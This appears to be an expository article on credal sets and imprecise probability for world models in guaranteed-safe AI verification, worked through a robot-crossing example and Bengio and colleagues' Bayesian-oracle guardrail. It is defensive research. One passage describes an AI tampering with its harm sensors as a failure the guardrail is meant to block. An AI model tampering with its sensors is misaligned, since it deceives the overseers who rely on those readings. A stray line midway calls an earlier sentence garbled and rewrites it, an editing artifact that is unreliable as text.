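# Imprecise probability and infra-Bayesian uncertainty for non-determinism in formal world models

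## Why a formal world model needs sets of probability distributions

Imprecise probability is a branch of probability theory that represents uncertainty with a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. Statisticians, engineers, economists and philosophers have used it for decades, mostly when the evidence is too thin to support an exact number. Infra-Bayesianism, a younger theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, generalises these sets and adds an account of how an agent should update and learn with them. AI safety researchers who do not think testing is enough use both theories to try to prove that an AI system will stay within stated limits. Such a proof needs a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, but nobody has a probability they could defend for some of what happens there, such as what a pedestrian does next.

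### World models, specifications and verifiers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave this line of research its name and vocabulary. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how an environment may evolve, given an AI system's actions. A *trajectory* is one complete course of events in the model. A *safety specification* states precisely what must not happen, or the maximum probability with which it may happen. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks the AI system against the specification, inside the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit.

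Without a world model, a verifier can only prove things about inputs and outputs, for example that a small change to a camera image never changes the steering command. To prove anything about whether people get hurt, it also needs a model of how the steering command affects the car and the people around it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10. Standardised tests and automated red-teaming are in the lower half. A level 9 verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the probability of failure is no higher than the certified number. The bound holds relative to the world model, so a perfect proof about a bad model is of very little use. They therefore also require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to *overapproximate* the real system, which means allowing everything the system can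 do and possibly more.

The same wish for coverage runs through Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a research programme at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. An ordinary evaluation puts a finite list of questions to a model, and if it turns up nothing bad, one has learned rather little about the questions that were not on the list. Dalrymple would prefer a guarantee over an infinite family of plausible initial conditions, with the share of unsafe trajectories below some fixed percentage under each of them. In symbols, with *I* for the family and ε for the tolerated risk:

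P_C(unsafe) ≤ ε  for every condition C in *I*.

The guarantee is a probability bound that holds for each member of the family *I* separately, so it needs no distribution over *I*. Most of what follows is about statements of this form.

ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks whether an autonomous agent stays within agreed limits, and to show it working in a domain such as balancing an electricity grid. The plan has since changed a good deal. In late 2026, ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, describes a £59m effort to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical cyber and cyber-physical systems, with an open call for cybersecurity projects. It also records that ARIA has cancelled the £18m machine-learning part of the programme. The theoretical work on representing different sources of uncertainty continues, although ARIA's *Funded projects* lists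 Kosoy's project as closed.

People are the hard part of most world models. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They advise modelling people with *non-determinism* in the automata-theory sense, which is distinct from randomness. The world model contains a set of behaviours for each person, any of which may itself involve chance, and the verifier has to establish that the specification holds for every one. For example, a driver approaching a crossing may brake, hold her speed, or brake with 90% probability. The set contains all three behaviours without assigning probabilities to them, so one can no longer prove a claim that holds only because most drivers brake.

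If this advice is followed to its limit, the set contains every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues put that case at level 5, the top of their scale of world models, where there is no world model and the specification must hold in every possible world. They think one might want that rigour for a system's sensors, but that it is out of reach for social phenomena. Almost nothing one would like to prove about a road is true in every conceivable world, so a useful model has to exclude some behaviours.

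### Deterministic, probabilistic, non-deterministic and partial models

Models differ in what they output for the next step, for example when a robot tries to move from the kerb to the middle of a road.

| Kind of model | What one step yields | The robot's attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | One next state | It reaches the middle |
| Probabilistic | A distribution over next states | It reaches the middle with probability 0.75 |
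| Non-deterministic | A set of next states, without weights | It reaches the middle or stays at the kerb |
| Partial | A next state, or nothing at all | The model covers dry roads only, and the road is wet |

A probabilistic model assumes less than a deterministic one, which Dalrymple calls "epistemic conservatism". In his view, non-determinism and partiality are separate forms of conservatism that probability does not dominate, even though a distribution can spread its weight as widely as one likes. His reason for keeping non-determinism is that not every space of possibilities comes with a probability measure.

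Averaging over possibilities requires a way to weight them. For a die, symmetry suggests a weight of one sixth for each face. On a line or in a volume there is Lebesgue measure, which is ordinary length or volume, and for rotations there is Haar measure, which treats every rotation alike. Either can define "uniform" over a bounded region, which gives a modeller who knows nothing else a neutral starting point. But a world model also has to range over things like the strategies a driver might follow. Each strategy is a rule that assigns an action to everything she might see, and there is no obvious sense in which two collections of such rules are the same size.

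A Bayesian can still write down some prior over drivers' strategies, and people do write down priors over very large spaces. But the argument shows that the weights would then come from the modeller. A safety certificate computed from them would depend on them, and nothing in the problem would help an auditor check them. I think this is too easily forgotten once the result is written as a number.

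 (That sentence came out garbled; it should read: the dependence is easy to lose sight of once the number is on the page.)

Partiality is the most modest of the four. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a world model need not make predictions about every property of the world, and that the predictions it does make need not be precise. They also give a related bound for a model that may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies the specification within the model for n steps, then the policy satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this bound is about 0.90 after 100 steps and about 0.37 after 1,000, so the guarantee is much weaker for long tasks.

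A realistic model will mix these kinds. Suppose the robot's move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The model then contains chance, because the move may fail, and non-determinism, because nothing fixes the exact probability, so one step yields a set of distributions. Dalrymple wants a single framework for both, which he describes as combining Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which one assigns no probability, and non-determinism is its formal counterpart.

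### From an average to a credal set

Suppose a modeller has several candidate models and does not know which is right. Each candidate gives a distribution over trajectories; call these P₁, …, Pₙ. A Bayesian attaches weights w₁, …, wₙ to the candidates, with the weights summing to 1, and computes for every trajectory τ

P(τ) = w₁P₁(τ) + … + wₙPₙ(τ).

Averaging the candidate models by weight gives the verifier a single distribution, which treats doubt about which model is right as ordinary chance. Suppose one candidate, with weight 0.01, makes a collision certain, and the other makes it impossible. The average puts the probability of a collision at 0.01, the same as for a single well-understood model with a 1% accident rate.

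A *credal set* keeps the candidate distributions separate and prefers none of them. It is a closed, convex set C of probability distributions. Convex means that C contains every mixture of its members. Closed means that C contains its own limits, so the smallest and largest values below exist when there are finitely many outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion.

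For an event X, the *lower* and *upper probability* are the smallest and largest probability that any member gives it:

P̲(X) = min { p(X) : p ∈ C }  and  P̅(X) = max { p(X) : p ∈ C }.

For a quantity f, such as a payoff that depends on the outcome ω, the *lower* and *upper expectation* are

E̲[f] = min { Σ p(ω) f(ω) : p ∈ C }  and  E̅[f] = max { Σ p(ω) f(ω) : p ∈ C },

where the sum runs over all outcomes. A probability is the special case in which f is 1 when X happens and 0 otherwise. The two bounds also determine each other, because P̅(X) = 1 − P̲(not X): the most probable a collision can be is one minus the least probable its absence can be. A specification that caps the probability of harm is therefore a condition on an upper probability, and a verifier can equally well treat it as a floor under the lower probability of no harm.

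The standard illustration is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are green or blue in unknown proportion, and someone draws one ball. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely (Functional Pearl)*, use it to introduce credal sets. The probability of red is 1/3. Write t for the probability of green; then blue has probability 2/3 − t, and t can be anything from 0 to 2/3. (Strictly, 60 balls allow only 61 values of t. Convexity fills in the rest.) The credal set is a line segment, with "no green balls" at one end and "no blue balls" at the other. So:

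- red has lower and upper probability 1/3;
- green has lower probability 0 and upper probability 2/3, and so does blue;
- "green or blue" has lower and upper probability 2/3.

The last line shows why one should keep the whole set and not just the interval for each colour. Adding the intervals for green and blue would put the probability of "green or blue" anywhere between 0 and 4/3. The upper bound is impossible and the lower bound is needlessly loose, because the separate intervals omit a fact that holds in every distribution in the set, which is that 60 of the balls are green or blue.

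The same thing happens with expectations. A ticket that pays £3 on green, £1 on blue and nothing on red has an expected value of 3t + (2/3 − t), or 2/3 + 2t, where t is the probability of green. The lower expectation is therefore about £0.67 and the upper expectation £2. Someone who took the lowest probability of each colour separately would value the ticket at zero in the worst case, though no possible urn gives it an expected value that low. The encyclopedia entry similarly warns that lower and upper probabilities are summaries that lose information.

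A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour would set t at 1/3 and treat the urn as if it held 30 balls of each. That distribution is also in the credal set, at the midpoint of the segment. Under it, the ticket is worth £1.33, but the distribution does not show that the number of red balls is known from a count, unlike the number of green ones.

### The robot at the road

The recurring example is slightly adapted from Liell-Cock and Staton. A robot starts at one side of a road and makes two moves. Each move succeeds with probability p, taking the robot from the start to the middle or from the middle to the far side. If a move fails, the robot stays where it is. We know only that p lies between 0.6 and 0.9. Because the traffic is in the middle of the road, the safety specification requires the probability of standing there after two moves to be at most 0.5.

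The two moves can produce four trajectories. The robot gets across if both moves succeed, with probability p², and stays at the start if both fail, with probability (1 − p)². It ends in the middle if exactly one move succeeds, which can happen in two ways, each with probability p(1 − p). The probability that matters, that of ending in the middle, is therefore 2p(1 − p).

A Bayesian needs a prior over p, and the obvious one is uniform between 0.6 and 0.9. If p is a fixed property of the robot, the same for both moves, the average of p is 0.75 and the average of p² is 0.57, so the robot ends in the middle with probability 2 × (0.75 − 0.57) = 0.36. If p is drawn independently for each move, the probability is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. The robot ends in the middle only when one move succeeds and the other fails. This is slightly less likely when both moves share one unknown p, because a success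 on the first move is then a sign that p is high, which makes a success on the second more likely.

Even a uniform prior requires choosing which quantity it is uniform over. One could as reasonably describe the robot by the average number of attempts it needs per successful move, which is 1/p and ranges from about 1.11 to 1.67. A uniform prior over that number, with p fixed across the two moves, gives about 0.38 instead of 0.36. The difference is harmless in this case, but a modeller who claims to know only the range has still made a choice that affects the certificate.

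Using the credal set avoids this decision. The probability of standing in the middle, 2p(1 − p), falls as p rises from 0.6 to 0.9, so the upper probability is 0.48, at p = 0.6, and the lower probability is 0.18, at p = 0.9. Since 0.48 is below 0.5, the robot meets the specification under every distribution in the set.

Liell-Cock and Staton's own version lets the success probability differ between the two moves, and each can take any value in the interval. They compute all four combinations of the interval's endpoints. Two low values give 0.48, two high values give 0.18, and one of each gives 0.42 in either order. The bounds match those for a single fixed p because of this particular event and interval, and we shouldn't expect them to match in general.

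Every Bayesian answer above lies between 0.18 and 0.48 because each comes from a mixture of admitted distributions. The credal set is convex, so it contains every such mixture. A bound that holds across the set therefore holds for every prior on p that stays within the interval.

With a limit of 0.5, the Bayesian model and the credal set both allow the robot to cross. With a limit of 0.4, the averaged model still allows it, at 0.36 or 0.375, but the credal set does not, because its highest probability is 0.48. The value 2p(1 − p) exceeds 0.4 for every p below about 0.72, so the Bayesian calculation certifies a robot even though the uniform prior gives about a 41 per cent chance that its p puts it over the limit. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the average over a large batch of robots with different values of p, 0.36 may well be the right number,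 but if it applies to this robot, it is hard to see how the average helps.

The same split appears in expectations. Liell-Cock and Staton score the outcomes at +10 for the far side, −10 for the middle and 0 for the start. With one fixed p, the expected score is 10p² − 20p(1 − p), which rises from −1.2 at p = 0.6 to 6.3 at p = 0.9 and averages 2.1 under the uniform prior. Crossing therefore beats staying at the kerb, which scores 0, when judged by the average but not when judged by the lower expectation.

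## Choosing what gets a probability and what gets a set, and how wide the set is

Every bound so far assumed that the robot at the road succeeds with probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Before running a verifier, a modeller has to decide whether to give the robot's move an interval or a single probability, and if an interval, what its endpoints are. The certificate depends heavily on both decisions, and mathematics alone can't settle either.

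### Sorting the unknowns

The kind of evidence matters as well as the amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts specific evidence, such as evidence that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, with unspecific evidence, such as evidence that its bias lies somewhere between two thirds and 1. Specific evidence supports a distribution, but unspecific evidence may support only a set even when it is reliable.

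For each unknown, one can ask, in order, whether anyone has measured its frequency in the conditions where the system will run, whether it will stay the same while the system runs, whether it reacts to what the system does, and whether the world model includes it at all. For driving, the answers are roughly as follows.

*Measured randomness* gets a distribution. Suppose the maker of the robot's range sensor has logged a million readings in the same light and weather, and 2% of them were wrong. A million readings still leave an interval around 2%, but by a standard 95% bound it extends at most 0.14 percentage points either way, so a single number is enough unless the specification is extremely tight.

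*A fixed but unknown parameter* can get either a probability or a set. Suppose the robot's success probability p is a property of its motor and doesn't change. If someone has measured p for a few hundred other robots from the same batch, a prior is fine, because the prior is then a measured frequency too. If this is the only robot of its kind, a prior over p would reflect only the modeller's taste, and a set based on test data is easier to defend. In both cases p has one correct value, and more testing will narrow it down.

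*A quantity that may change* usually needs a set. The grip of the robot's wheels, for example, changes with rain, dust and wear. A prior over one constant grip leads to overconfidence, because the posterior narrows as measurements accumulate, even if they were all taken on dry days and the next day is wet. The set should cover the whole range that the grip can take during operation, which may be much wider than the uncertainty about its average. If there are good weather statistics, a distribution over the changes is reasonable, and the set only has to cover what that distribution doesn't capture.

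*The choices of people and other agents* also get a set, as Dalrymple and colleagues advise, mainly because people react to the robot. Data on how often drivers brake come from drivers who had never met this robot, and drivers may brake less once they learn that it always stops for them. Somebody who wants to cause an accident will look for behaviour that is rare in the data. Physical limits still shrink the set, since no car can brake harder than its tyres allow. A distribution may be fine for the number of cars per hour, which the robot hardly affects.

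*Missing physics* is harder to handle because the model has no parameter to put an interval around. For example, it may leave out spilled oil or a failing bridge deck. A modeller can restrict the model to conditions where it has been validated, which makes it partial, or reserve a small probability ε for "something else happens" and assume nothing about what that is. Choosing ε takes judgement, though incident records from similar machines can help.

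### Should a credence ever be a set?

A *credence* is a degree of belief. Some philosophers hold that an ideally rational agent would never need more than one number for it, in which case the sets above are at best a workaround for our limitations. The best-known argument comes from Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*. Take someone whose credence in a claim H covers the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, and tell her that she will get two offers, one right after the other:

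- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

Taking both bets pays $5 whatever happens. An agent with an exact credence q values bet A at 15 − 25q dollars and bet B at 25q − 10 dollars. She wants A if q is below 0.6 and B if q is above 0.4, so she never turns down both. For the agent with the range, the expected value of A runs from −$5 to $12.50 and that of B from −$7.50 to $10. She isn't required to take either bet, so she may decline both and forgo a certain $5.

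A rule that anyone who refuses A must accept B would be odd, because it would treat someone who has refused A differently from someone who was never offered it, even though their prospects from B are the same. Another idea is to keep the interval and bet according to its midpoint. Elga added in a later correction that this midpoint rule has even worse problems than he had claimed. One problem is that with three possible outcomes and no information, every interval runs from 0 to 1, so every midpoint is 1/2 and the midpoints sum to 1.5 instead of 1.

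Bradley and Steele's *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) replies that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise agent can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The two bets illustrate one way to do this. Suppose the agent judges her total winnings by their lower expectation and thinks ahead. If she already holds A, her lower expectation is −$5, and adding B turns this into a certain $5, so she would accept B. She therefore compares a certain $5 with the $0 she gets by refusing everything, and accepts A. She needs no special rule and no power to bind her future self, but she does have to judge the bets together rather than in isolation. A verifier already does this because it checks a whole policy.

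So the argument seems to count against some ways of deciding with sets, not against the sets themselves. The case for sets starts from the difference between being indifferent and being undecided. Suppose someone is indifferent between a £10 ticket on red and a £10 ticket on green in Ellsberg's urn. They should then prefer the green ticket if it pays 10p more, but many people would still have no preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this insensitivity to small improvements as a sign that someone cannot compare the options, which a single probability cannot represent.

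Defenders of sharp credences argue that people eventually have to choose, and that the choice reveals a best guess. Critics of precise Bayesianism accept that a person can be made to name a number, but deny that the number was her belief all along. They also object that theorems showing a consistent agent acts *as if* she had exact probabilities don't establish which probabilities the evidence supports. A better argument for precision is that skilled forecasters who give exact probabilities for political events do clearly better than chance, so their hunches must carry information that a wide interval would discard. That seems right where there is a track record, but there is none for drivers' reactions to a machine they have never seen.

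The usual compromise is a *hierarchical prior*, in which the modeller puts a distribution over all the values of p in the set instead of choosing one, perhaps with another distribution over the parameters of the first. This can give implausible values less weight than plausible ones, and the modeller can update it on data using Bayes' rule alone. She can also report the probability that p is on the wrong side of a limit instead of averaging over p. But the weights need a justification, and a modeller who could not choose between values of p may not be able to choose between weightings of them either. Treating all weightings as equal raises the earlier problem of choosing which quantity to be uniform over. In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) also regard credal sets as philosophically better justified than hierarchical models.

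One objection to using sets is that their edges are arbitrary too, since it is hard to justify 0.6 to 0.9 over 0.58 to 0.91. This is a serious worry in epistemology, where the usual answer is only that two somewhat arbitrary edges commit one to less than a fully specified prior does. Verifiers have a better answer. If one set contains another, its upper probabilities are at least as high, so a certificate computed from the larger set also holds for the smaller one. A modeller who is unsure where an edge belongs can therefore move it outwards, which may make the result less useful but won't make it false. Priors in general have no comparable safe direction, because a change that raises the probability of one accident will often lower that of another.

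The modeller can also work backwards from the limit. With the same limit of 0.4 as before, p must be at least about 0.724. The modeller can publish that number and ask whether the evidence rules out all lower values, so nobody has to agree on exactly where the set ends.

None of this settles what an ideal reasoner would believe, but a safety certificate doesn't depend on the answer. Someone with sharp credences can still want to know the highest probability of a collision across all the models her colleagues find credible.

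### Constructing the set

Modellers can construct a credal set in several standard ways, which need different inputs. The choice depends mostly on the kind of ignorance they want to express.

Probability intervals are the most direct. The modeller gives each outcome i a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ, and the set contains every distribution that respects them:

C = { p : lᵢ ≤ p(i) ≤ uᵢ for every i, and Σ p(i) = 1 }.

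The bounds for the three colours in Ellsberg's urn define a set of probability distributions. A set defined this way is empty unless the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1. Some bounds may also be looser than the others imply. If a driver brakes with probability at least 0.7, she accelerates with probability at most 0.3, even if the modeller gave 0.5 as the upper bound. An interval Markov decision process models states, actions and random transitions, with one such set for each state and action. Intervals cannot express relations between outcomes, such as "braking is at least twice as likely as accelerating", but the modeller can add this relation as a linear constraint, and the set stays convex.

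*Contamination* starts from a distribution P₀ that the modeller mostly trusts, and mixes it with an arbitrary one:

C = { (1 − ε)P₀ + εQ : Q is any distribution }.

For an event X that is neither certain nor impossible, the lower probability is (1 − ε)P₀(X) and the upper probability is (1 − ε)P₀(X) + ε. This set suits cases where the model is missing some physics, because Q can put all its weight on the worst outcome. Suppose P₀ is the earlier model with independent moves, in which the robot ends in the middle with probability 0.375, and the modeller allows ε = 0.05 for events outside the model over the whole crossing. The upper probability is then 0.95 × 0.375 + 0.05, or about 0.41. However good P₀ is, the upper probability of any harmful outcome is at least ε, so a modeller who wants to certify a risk of one in a million must first justify an ε smaller than that.

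A *ball* contains every distribution within some distance r of an estimate P̂:

C = { P : d(P, P̂) ≤ r }.

The result depends a good deal on the choice of distance. *Total variation* distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P̂ give to any event. Under this distance, the upper probability of any possible event X is P̂(X) + r, capped at 1. Another common choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(i) log(P(i)/P̂(i)), is infinite whenever P gives positive probability to an outcome that has probability zero under P̂. This can hide risks in safety work. If P̂ consists of observed frequencies and the robot has never fallen over, every distribution in the ball assigns probability zero to a fall, however large r is.

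The *imprecise Dirichlet model*, due to the statistician Peter Walley, starts from a set of priors and updates all of them. Suppose outcome i has occurred nᵢ times in n trials. A Dirichlet prior acts like a stock of imaginary earlier trials. Walley fixes the size of this stock, s, and lets its division among the outcomes be anything at all. The probability that the next trial gives outcome i then lies between

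nᵢ/(n + s)  and  (nᵢ + s)/(n + s).

The lower end of the interval is the probability of outcome i if none of the s imaginary trials gave i, and the upper end is the probability if all of them did. Before any data, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which represents complete ignorance in a way no single prior can. The modeller has to choose s, usually 1 or 2.

A *confidence region* contains every distribution that the data do not rule out at some chosen error rate δ. For a single success probability and a fixed number n of independent trials, Hoeffding's inequality says that the observed frequency p̂ is further than t from p with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the set

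C = { p : |p − p̂| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ) }.

With m outcomes instead of two, a similar inequality gives one principled way to choose the radius of a ball around the observed frequencies. The ball contains every distribution p for which Σ|p(i) − p̂(i)| is at most √( 2 ln((2ᵐ − 2)/δ) / n ).

### 63 successes in 84 trials

Suppose the engineers tested the robot's move 84 times and it succeeded 63 times, an observed frequency of 0.75. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln 40 / 168), about 0.148, so the interval runs from 0.602 to 0.898. Rounded outwards, this is the running example's interval of 0.6 to 0.9. The imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 2 gives 63/86 to 65/86, or 0.733 to 0.756.

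The first interval is almost thirteen times as wide as the second, although both come from the same 84 trials, because they measure different things. Hoeffding's interval is about p itself, and the procedure that produces it misses the true p in at most 5% of experiments. The Dirichlet interval is about the posterior mean of p, which is the predicted probability for the next move. It shows how much that mean varies across the priors in Walley's set, which is very little because each prior counts for only two imaginary trials against 84 real ones. It leaves out the spread of each posterior, which has a standard deviation of nearly 0.05.

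This also explains why the two intervals shrink at different speeds. The width of the Dirichlet interval is s/(n + s), which falls to 0.1 after 18 trials. The width of Hoeffding's interval is proportional to 1/√n and reaches 0.1 after 738 trials.

Two further calculations help to separate these effects. The Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, has the same 95% guarantee as Hoeffding's and runs from roughly 0.644 to 0.838, so some of the Hoeffding interval's width comes only from its simpler formula. Taking the central 95% of each posterior in the Dirichlet model, instead of just its mean, gives ranges that together cover roughly 0.635 to 0.84. The right-hand column below shows, for each range, the highest probability that the robot ends in the middle of the road, which is 2p(1 − p) at the lowest p.

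| Method | Range for p | Highest probability of ending in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, 95% | 0.602 to 0.898 | 0.479 |
| Clopper–Pearson, 95% | 0.644 to 0.838 | 0.459 |
| Dirichlet model, 95% of every posterior | 0.635 to 0.840 | 0.464 |
| Dirichlet model, means only | 0.733 to 0.756 | 0.392 |

With a limit of 0.4, only the last row passes. (A limit of 0.5 would not separate the methods, since 2p(1 − p) never exceeds 0.5 when both moves share one p.) But a robot with p = 0.70 has a probability of 0.42, which is above the limit, and it still succeeds at least 63 times in 84 trials about 19% of the time. Certifying robots by treating the Dirichlet means as the set of possible values would therefore regularly approve robots that exceed the limit.

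For a claim about this particular robot, then, the set has to come from a confidence region or from the full posteriors. The Dirichlet means show only how much a prediction about the next move depends on the prior, which here is very little. A Bayesian who uses a single uniform prior over p and reports the whole posterior would also notice the problem, because she would find about a 32% chance that p is below 0.724.

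Hoeffding's inequality gives loose bounds on the probability of rare harms. Suppose the robot never fell over in the 84 trials. An exact 95% upper bound on the probability of a fall is then 0.035, while the one-sided Hoeffding bound is 0.13. The Dirichlet model's upper end is 2/86, about 0.023, which is again too low to serve as a 95% bound.

The 95% has to appear on the certificate next to the risk bound, because the interval may not contain the true p. A stricter δ of 0.01 widens Hoeffding's interval to between 0.572 and 0.928, and a model with hundreds of intervals needs a stricter δ for each if the 95% is to cover all of them at once. The 95% also requires that the engineers fix the number of trials in advance and not stop when the results look good, that the trials be independent, and that p be the same on the real road as on the test track. If p differs on the road, more trials on the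 track won't correct the interval, and the modeller should widen it by hand or add contamination.

### Credal sets from neural networks

Researchers can no longer count successes when a neural network supplies part of the world model, such as a prediction of where a car will be in two seconds, because the network may never receive the same input twice. Instead, they have tried to make the network output a credal set.

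Caprio and colleagues do this with Bayesian neural networks, which have a distribution over their weights rather than a single value for each. Training one requires a prior over the weights and a *likelihood*, which says how probable the data are for given weights. The user picks a handful of priors and a handful of likelihoods instead of one of each. The method computes a posterior for every pair and takes all mixtures of these posteriors, so a finite number of training runs represents infinitely many networks. For a new input, each posterior gives a predictive distribution, and together these span a credal set of predictions.

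The size of the predictive set shows how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which distribution is right, rather than from chance. Caprio and colleagues report that the method predicted vehicle motion and controlled an artificial pancreas better than an ordinary ensemble of Bayesian networks. The method takes more computation because each extra prior adds more posteriors, and it can only approximate each one.

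*Epistemic Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Manchingal, 2025), instead uses *random-set* networks. An ordinary classifier divides a total weight of 1 among single classes. A random-set network may also put weight on sets of classes, for example 0.3 on "car or lorry" without dividing it between the two. The lower probability of any set of classes is the total weight on its subsets, and the credal set contains every distribution consistent with all these lower bounds. Ten classes have 1,013 sets of two or more, so the method selects a small number beforehand, 20 in one of the experiments. The credal sets were mostly narrow for pictures like those the network was trained on, but their width varied much more for unfamiliar pictures. The thesis also applies the idea to weather recognition for autonomous racing cars, and to language models, where the network assigns weights to sets of possible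 next words.

These widths are useful as a warning that the network's predictions may be unreliable. They are a weaker basis for a safety claim than the interval from 84 trials, because the width depends on the priors the user picked or how the network was trained, and nothing guarantees that the distribution on a new road lies inside the set. One would still have to test how often it does.

### Keeping the prior and searching for the most cautious theory

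The main alternative for AI safety keeps a single prior and becomes cautious only at the end. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that checks each action before an AI system takes it. The paper compares the problem to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote may go against that member, so the only way to be sure of not underestimating the danger is to listen to the member who predicts the most harm. Members whose theories fit the data badly are less credible and can be dismissed first.

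Formally, there is a countable list of theories. Each gives probabilities for the observations and for a harmful event H, given an action and its context x. The prior P gives every theory i a weight, and Bayes' rule turns the weights into a posterior as the data Z come in. To find the plausible theories, rank them by posterior weight. A theory stays in the set *I*ᵅ if its own weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Write i* for the true theory. The main result is that, if α < δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

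P(H | Z, i*, x) ≤ max { P(H | Z, i, x) : i ∈ *I*ᵅ }

at every time and for every action and context. In words, the true risk of harm is no higher than the risk according to the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. The guardrail blocks an action if this maximum exceeds a threshold.

The proof uses the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight. If the data come from that theory, this inverse never rises in expectation from one observation to the next. Because it is also positive, Ville's inequality gives it at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. The true theory therefore has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior weight, and it remains in the set while it stays above that level. Unlike the Hoeffding interval, the bound holds at all times at once, so it doesn't matter when someone decides to look. The observations don't have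 to be independent.

Suppose four theories have posterior weights of 0.60, 0.30, 0.0999 and 0.0001, and predict harm from some action with probability 0.01, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.9. The weighted average is about 0.04. With α = 0.0005, only the first three theories stay in the set, so the guardrail uses their highest prediction, 0.3. That α is valid for δ = 0.05 if, for example, the true theory had a prior weight of 0.02.

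Bengio and colleagues also prove a weaker bound that needs no ranking. The bound is the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, divided by δP(i*). In this example it is about 30, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and no two theories are identical, then after enough data the theory with the largest product predicts at least as much harm as the true one, and no division is necessary. The proof gives no estimate of how much data is enough.

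The Bayesian oracle therefore also uses a set and a worst case, and it uses the prior to decide which theories belong to the set. Its conditions differ from those of the constructions above. The true theory must be on the list with positive prior weight, and α must be smaller than δ times that weight. Since nobody knows which theory is true, the user needs a lower bound on the true theory's prior weight.

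Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong otherwise in an earlier version of their paper. Their example has a fair coin and two theories with equal prior weights, one giving heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. The posterior never settles, and repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to certainty in each of the two wrong theories.

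The test of the guardrail used a small simulated task, a "bandit" with ten possible actions and a hidden vector of ten binary digits that determines each action's average reward. If the reward in any round exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent starts by assigning equal probability to all 1,024 possible vectors. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent collected little reward. With α close to 1, it blocked almost nothing, and the bandit often exploded. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that averages over the posterior.

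Because the true vector has a prior weight of 1/1024, the theorem's guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires α to be below 0.00005, well within the range where the guardrail blocks nearly everything. The settings that performed well had no useful guarantee, and for large α the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that were harmful half the time. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems, before the computation needed to obtain the posterior and to find the most cautious theory while the system is running.

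The maximum clearly beats the average on one problem, sensor tampering. Suppose two theories agree about everything, except that one predicts when harm *occurs* and the other predicts when the sensors *record* harm. As long as the sensors work, both theories fit the data equally well, so evidence can't change their relative weights. An average would keep giving some weight to the theory on which tampering with the sensors is harmless. But if α is small enough, both theories very probably stay in the set until the recording first fails, so a guardrail that uses the maximum can block the first attempt at tampering.

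The list of theories determines how much of the sorting at the start of this section a Bayesian oracle makes unnecessary. The oracle can in principle handle a drifting grip if some theory on the list gives the right probabilities for the drift. To handle the driver at the crossing, it would need a single theory that gives the right probability to each thing she might do, including her reactions to the robot. Her choices went into a set because nobody could supply those probabilities. Infra-Bayesian learning weakens this requirement by letting each hypothesis itself be a set.

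## Extending the set from single steps to whole trajectories

The interval from 0.6 to 0.9 bounds the success probability of a single move by the robot at the road. The safety specification is about where the robot is after two moves, so a verifier needs a set of distributions over whole trajectories, which the interval alone doesn't determine. The modeller also has to decide how the success probability of one move relates to that of the next, and this decision can change whether the robot meets the specification.

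### Three numbers for two moves

The first move starts at the kerb. The second starts from the middle of the road if the first succeeded, and from the kerb if it failed. To give every trajectory a probability, one therefore needs three numbers: the success probability a of the first move, the success probability b of a second move from the middle, and the success probability c of a second move from the kerb. The robot ends in the middle if it gets there and then fails to leave, or if it fails at first and then gets there. The probability of this is

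a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c.

The interval puts each of the three numbers a, b and c between 0.6 and 0.9 but doesn't specify how they are related. We can imagine an opponent, called *nature* in this literature, who picks the numbers to make harm as likely as possible. How the numbers are related then depends on when nature has to choose and what it knows at that point.

If Nature must pick *one value and use it at every step*, then a, b and c all equal p, the formula becomes 2p(1 − p), and the probability ranges from 0.18 to 0.48, as before.

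Nature may instead fix *a separate value for each move in advance*. These values can't depend on whether the first move succeeds, so b and c must be equal, but a can differ from them. Liell-Cock and Staton's version of the example uses this timing, and the range is again 0.18 to 0.48.

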